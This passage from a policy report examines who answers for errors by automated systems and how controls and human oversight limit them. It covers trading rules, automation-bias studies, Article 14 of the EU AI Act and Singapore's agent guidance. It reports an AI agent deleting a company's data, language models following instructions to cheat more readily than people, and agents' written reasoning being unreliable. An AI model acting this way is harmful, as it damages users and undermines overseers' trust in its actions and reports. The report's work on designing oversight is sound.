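That fits a third position, that whoever deploys a system should answer for its errors, whatever their origin. One argument for this comes from Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which proposed placing losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. The deployer is often that party, since it decides where to use the system and what limits to put on it. The deployer also collects the benefits and is easy for victims to find. Moffatt knew he had dealt with Air Canada but had no way of knowing who had built its chatbot.

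The rule works less well when the deployer is small and the fault is inside a product it bought. PocketOS could have kept a powerful token away from its agent, but it could not have retrained the model or added a delay to Railway's deletions. If only deployers pay, suppliers have less reason to fix such faults. The usual solution is to let the victim claim from the deployer and the deployer claim from the supplier. This works only if contracts don't block the deployer's claim and the supplier has to share its logs.

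### How observers divide the blame

Juries, voters and employers also assign blame, usually without consulting statutes first. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people assign blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control of it. One drove and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

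When only one of the two drivers made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. This is roughly how they should respond to an error created by the machine or to a purely human one. But when a person and a machine shared the car and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

Joint errors like these are common among the cases in this report. If jurors respond as the participants did, they will tend to blame the person too much in cases where the machine also needed fixing. Awad and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest that national safety rules may work better than letting juries set the standards for such cars. However, the participants judged short written stories, without hearing lawyers argue or examining evidence as a jury does.

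*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found over three studies that people who attributed more of a human-like mind to an AI system also blamed it more for moral wrongs. A company that gives its agent a name and a friendly voice may therefore lead people to place some blame on the agent, even though the agent can't compensate anyone. The written confession of the agent that deleted PocketOS's data could have had a similar effect on readers.

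Experiments suggest that some people use machines to distance themselves from their own dishonesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them cheat without telling it to lie. Only 12 to 16 percent of this group were honest.

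Köbis and colleagues also gave human agents and language models the same instructions to cheat. The models were much more likely to comply, while people often refused even though refusing cost them money. The experiment is nearly a laboratory version of the manual-execution test. When a model carries out a dishonest instruction that a human assistant would have refused, the error is joint, because the person asked for the wrong thing and the model did not refuse. If the person had instead set a vague goal such as "maximize profit", they could truthfully deny having asked for a lie, and a court that looked for guilty knowledge, as the majority did in *Quoine*, might find none.

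## What each kind of error requires of oversight

Oversight is meant to stop errors or limit them, whereas courts award compensation after an error has done harm. Which controls work depends on where the error enters the decision process.

### Matching controls to errors

In an amplified error, the machine does what a person asked, so a control has to check the request or restrict what the machine can do with it. A size limit rejects any instruction above a set amount. A rate limit caps the number of actions per minute, which gives people more time to notice a mistake. A permission limit rules out some actions. PocketOS would have kept its data if its token had allowed changes to web domains but no deletions. A delay before an irreversible action lets people cancel it, as Railway's 48-hour wait before deletions now does.

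A size limit catches only mistakes that are large compared with ordinary business. Citigroup's New York limit would have stopped the London order, but no size limit would catch a loan threshold typed as 3,500 instead of 2,500. To catch a wrong but plausible figure, the lender needs a second record of what the person meant. Two clerks could each type the threshold from the written policy, and the software could compare the entries. If each clerk mistypes one figure in 1,000 and their slips are unrelated, both will mistype the same figure about once in a million entries. The comparison would still miss a mistake in the policy, because both clerks would copy it.

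To catch an error that the system itself created, someone has to examine its output. Testers can run the program on inputs with known answers before it goes into use and after every change. While it runs, a second program can compare its output with its input, for example by checking that a broker never buys more shares than its customers ordered. Reviewers can also recompute some of the answers by an independent method. If a program ignores "JPY" on a loan form, a clerk rereading the form would notice it, but a second program built from the same code would ignore it too.

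Tests find only the faults that the test cases trigger, and the fault in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's system occurred only when seven conditions were met at once. Comparing a system's output with its input avoids that problem, but it requires a simple rule that connects the two. Such a rule exists for share orders but not for a chatbot's answer to a grieving passenger, which the airline would have to compare with its written policy instead.

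No single firm can reliably prevent an interaction failure, because each sees only its own orders, but an exchange sees everyone's and can halt all trading at once. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), trading venues must have mechanisms for managing volatility and policies for suspending access and cancelling trades. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes.

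| Control | Citigroup's mistyped order | Knight's router | The Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit on the order as typed | Stops it | Misses it, because the customers' orders were correct | Misses it, because the fund meant to sell that much |
| Comparing trades with orders | Misses it, because the trades matched the typed order | Stops it | Misses it, because the programs followed their instructions |
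| Limit on the firm's total position | Stops it if the limit is low enough | Stops it within seconds | Misses it, because the fast traders' holdings stayed small |
| Halt by the exchange | Acts only after prices have moved | Acts only after prices have moved | Gives buyers time to return |

Each of the first two controls misses the kind of error the other catches, so a firm with only one of them is still exposed to the other kind. Either control can stop a joint error, since that requires both a human mistake and a machine fault. A limit on the total position is the most useful single control for a trading firm because it works whatever produced the orders.

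A control against one kind of error can worsen another. In the Flash Crash, automatic pauses protected individual firms but also removed buyers the market needed.

### The American market access rule

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced it six months after the Flash Crash. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

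- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders outside suitable price or size limits, whether singly or over a short period
- reject orders that look like duplicates
- allow only approved people and accounts to use the trading systems
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

Size limits mainly catch amplified errors, while a check for duplicates suits a program that repeats orders. The credit and capital limits cover both because they apply to the total. But they work only if they are checked after the last program that can create an order, and most of Knight's checks came before the router.

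The rule also requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks, so a customer can't loosen the limits. The broker must review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule lets each broker choose its own numerical limits, which makes sense because an order that is normal for a pension fund could ruin a small trading firm. But a broker may set a limit too high to help. And since each broker limits only its own exposure, the rule offers little protection against an interaction failure in which every firm's exposure is modest.

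### The European rules for algorithmic trading

The European Union's rules, in a regulation known as RTS 6, are much more detailed, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) states the principle behind them: "Different types of risks should be addressed by different types of controls." The British text, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers each stage from testing to emergencies.

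| Stage | What the firm must do | Error it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test the program away from live systems | Originated |
| Before use | Set limits on orders, positions and the number of markets | Either |
| At each material change | Have a designated person review it, and record who made and approved it | Originated |
| Before each order | Block extreme prices, values and volumes | Amplified |
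| During trading | Switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | Originated |
| During trading | Alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event | Either |
| After trading | Compare the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers | Originated |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | Either |

Each year the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. Staff can send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorized it.

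Some of these controls are weaker than they sound. The emergency cancellation, or kill function, removes orders that are still waiting but can't reverse completed trades. Comparing Knight's records with an exchange's would not necessarily have exposed the fault either. The router's trades didn't match what customers had ordered, but they had taken place, so the two sets of records could have agreed.

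The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, addressed that gap in a February 2026 briefing. The version published by the Dutch regulator AFM says that firms should check the small child orders and also limit the parent order. They should then check that the child orders together never exceed the parent order, in case the program gets stuck in a loop. These checks would have caught Knight's error almost at once.

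The briefing also covers warnings like the 711 that Citigroup's trader dismissed. A limit that a trader can override, even with a colleague's consent, doesn't count as a hard block. For softer warnings, ESMA recommends making the trader take an active step to proceed, such as retyping the order's details. Retyping is slower than clicking "OK", but it gives a trader who has put a number in the wrong box another chance to notice. ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers, which would show when a warning appears so often that people have stopped reading it.

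Firms' limits on orders appear to be better than their testing. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten firms examined had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many firms placed these controls on an internal server so that an order that breached them could not go out. But some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions, and firms that bought their programs relied on the supplier's simulations. Some compliance staff knew too little about the programs to challenge the people running them.

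The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that traded mainly with their own money. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, further data and meetings, and did not measure how many errors the controls stopped. It asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make progress.

### How long people have to intervene

Many of these rules end with a person who can stop the machine. How much that person can save depends on how fast the harm builds up. If a faulty machine does harm at a steady rate until somebody stops it, then:

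harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an AI agent updates customer records at 50 changes a minute, and a reviewer checks its work every ten minutes. At a random moment, a fault starts making every change wrong. The reviewer's next check comes five minutes later on average and ten at worst. She then needs three minutes to decide that something is wrong and one minute to stop the agent. By then, the agent has made 50 × (5 + 3 + 1) = 450 bad changes on average, and 50 × (10 + 3 + 1) = 700 at worst.

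This assumes that she recognizes the fault the first time she looks. If she recognizes it with probability *q* at each look and looks every *T* minutes, she will need 1/*q* looks on average, so:

average time to notice = *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

If the reviewer has only a 50 percent chance of noticing the fault at each look, the average wait before it is noticed rises from 5 minutes to 15, and the number of bad changes rises to 950. Rare faults are harder to spot. The agent makes 500 changes between looks, and the reviewer may have time to read only 30 of them. If one change in 100 is wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain no bad changes 74 percent of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

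The formula also shows when human intervention can't be fast enough. If the company can tolerate 100 bad changes, it has two minutes from the start of the fault to stop the agent. The reviewer needs four minutes to decide and stop it even if she notices the fault immediately, so checking more often won't solve the problem.

| Arrangement | Average bad changes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer looks every ten minutes | 450 | 700 |
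| Reviewer looks every two minutes | 250 | 300 |
| Alert reaches her within five seconds | about 200 | 204 |
| Agent waits for approval after every 100 changes | 50 | 100 |
| Changes take effect after 15 minutes, with a look every ten | 0 | 0 |

Each of the five rows describes what happens if the reviewer recognizes the fault at her first opportunity. The last two arrangements meet the company's target because they don't depend on her speed, but both have drawbacks. If she still checks only every ten minutes, an agent that stops after 100 changes to wait for her will do a fifth of its usual work. A 15-minute delay is harmless for most deletions but unworkable for trading shares. If she misses the fault once, it can continue for longer than the delay, and up to 450 bad changes take effect.

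Even if Knight had received an alert after five seconds and stopped the system one minute later, it would have held a position of about $160 million, some 80 times its unenforced limit.

### Human review as a remedy

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may accept a wrong answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. Errors of omission occur when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission occur when a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

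Tesla's driver assistance system shows how automation can amplify human error. American safety investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently contributed, and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more alerts, but Kahn and colleagues note that the update included no training and that users could easily ignore its instructions. The investigators opened a new inquiry in April 2024. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident, but that well-designed checks on both the person and the machine can reduce the risk.

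Giving people better information does not always help. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it did not flag and followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments on the screen were always correct. Students without the aid monitored the flight better.

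Advice from language models can have a similar effect on experts. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to consult. All had been trained to use AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others. Even with training and other resources at hand, they let some of the errors through. The trial was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone.

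In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two problems. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, as a result, the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a program's accuracy by saying that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when the program is wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

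Defenders of human review can reply that it works when the reviewer has information that did not come from the machine, enough time to use it, and the authority to stop the machine. Australia's compliance officers had such information before Robodebt. Horizon's subpostmasters lacked both the information and the authority, and JPMorgan's model reviewers came under pressure to approve the model.

This reply is right about what reviewers need, but the flight experiment suggests that independent information isn't enough, since the students had it on the screen. The Citigroup trader also had the true value, enough time and the power to cancel. But the trader was checking their own work and expected it to be right. A separate reviewer who forms a judgment before seeing the machine's answer has less reason to drift toward it. RTS 6 similarly requires a second person, who doesn't report to the trader,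 to monitor trading. ESMA adds that the head of the trading desk is not independent enough.

A firm can also measure whether its reviewers help. It could plant known errors among the cases they see, count how many they catch, and count how often they overturn correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review reduces the total only when:

share of errors caught × error rate > share of correct decisions overturned × (1 − error rate)

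Suppose 10 of the agent's 500 changes are wrong. A reviewer who catches 3 of them but wrongly reverses 2 percent of the other 490 leaves 7 old errors and adds about 10 new ones, so the records contain more errors after the review than before it. A reviewer who catches 8 and wrongly reverses one leaves only 3 errors. Results like these would supply the evidence Green asks for, provided the planted errors resemble real ones and the reviewers don't know which errors were planted.

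### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

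- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

These abilities affect all three times in the formula, since monitoring shortens the time to notice, good explanations shorten the time to decide, and a stop button shortens the time to stop. RTS 6 sets a five-second limit for alerts, but Article 14 sets no limit for any of the three times. It requires only that oversight measures be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

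Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. In those cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt from this rule.

Green's objection applies to part of this. The doctors' trial suggests that people can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, although warnings have reduced the bias in at least one other experiment. An overseer also needs "AI literacy, training and authority" (IAPP, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*), which a stop button doesn't provide.

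*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act requires risk management, good data, record keeping, accuracy and robustness as well as human oversight. Oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after those other measures. If regulators enforce the other requirements, a provider can't excuse an inaccurate program by assigning a person to oversee it.

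The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates can generally continue without meeting the duty until their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore use an older program for years after 2027 without the safeguards that a new one would need.

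AI used for trading does not currently count as high-risk under the act, as ESMA notes in its briefing, so RTS 6 remains the main source of controls on it. ESMA also warns that when a program keeps learning, many small adjustments can add up to a large change in behavior that goes untested because no single adjustment was big enough to trigger a new test.

### Guidance for AI agents

Singapore has published some of the most specific advice on AI agents. On 22 January 2026, its government launched a framework for organizations that use them (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarizes the framework's recommendations on permissions, approval and logs.

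It recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires (least privilege) and limiting its ability to write to databases. The PocketOS deletion shows that an organization also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. Amazon's practice of giving an agent the same permissions as its operator does not fit easily with least privilege, because an engineer usually has access for many tasks.

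Organizations should define checkpoints at which a person must give approval before the agent continues. Mayer Brown reports that the framework adds regular audits and real-time monitoring to counter automation bias. The choice of checkpoints determines how much time a reviewer has for each decision. If the agent makes 50 changes a minute and she must approve them all, she has 1.2 seconds for each. If only one change in 500 is irreversible and she approves only those, she has ten minutes for each.

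Logs of the agent's planning and reasoning let people verify what it did. They help investigators classify an error, though they do not stop it. Because an agent's written reasoning can be unreliable, a log should also contain the user's request, the permissions in force, every command and every approval.

Financial regulators have begun to write their own rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The requirements on oversight and risk management take effect a year later. Those on life-cycle controls take effect on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*. American bank regulators left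 agents out of their new model risk guidance, although the OCC's November framework covers them.

A separate white paper from the financial industry, written under a MAS initiative, proposes a framework for controlling AI agents while they work, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, the framework defines how an agent's actions are authorized, how human oversight begins and what the system records at each decision. The framework is not binding, and Fintech News Singapore describes it as a potential approach to managing agents' actions.

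Least privilege and approval checkpoints work one agent at a time, much as the market access rule works one broker at a time. They would do little if many firms' agents made the same mistake at once while each stayed within its permissions. In share trading, exchanges can halt the whole market when that happens. Agents that delete files, send payments or change software at many different companies have no common exchange, so nobody can stop them all.
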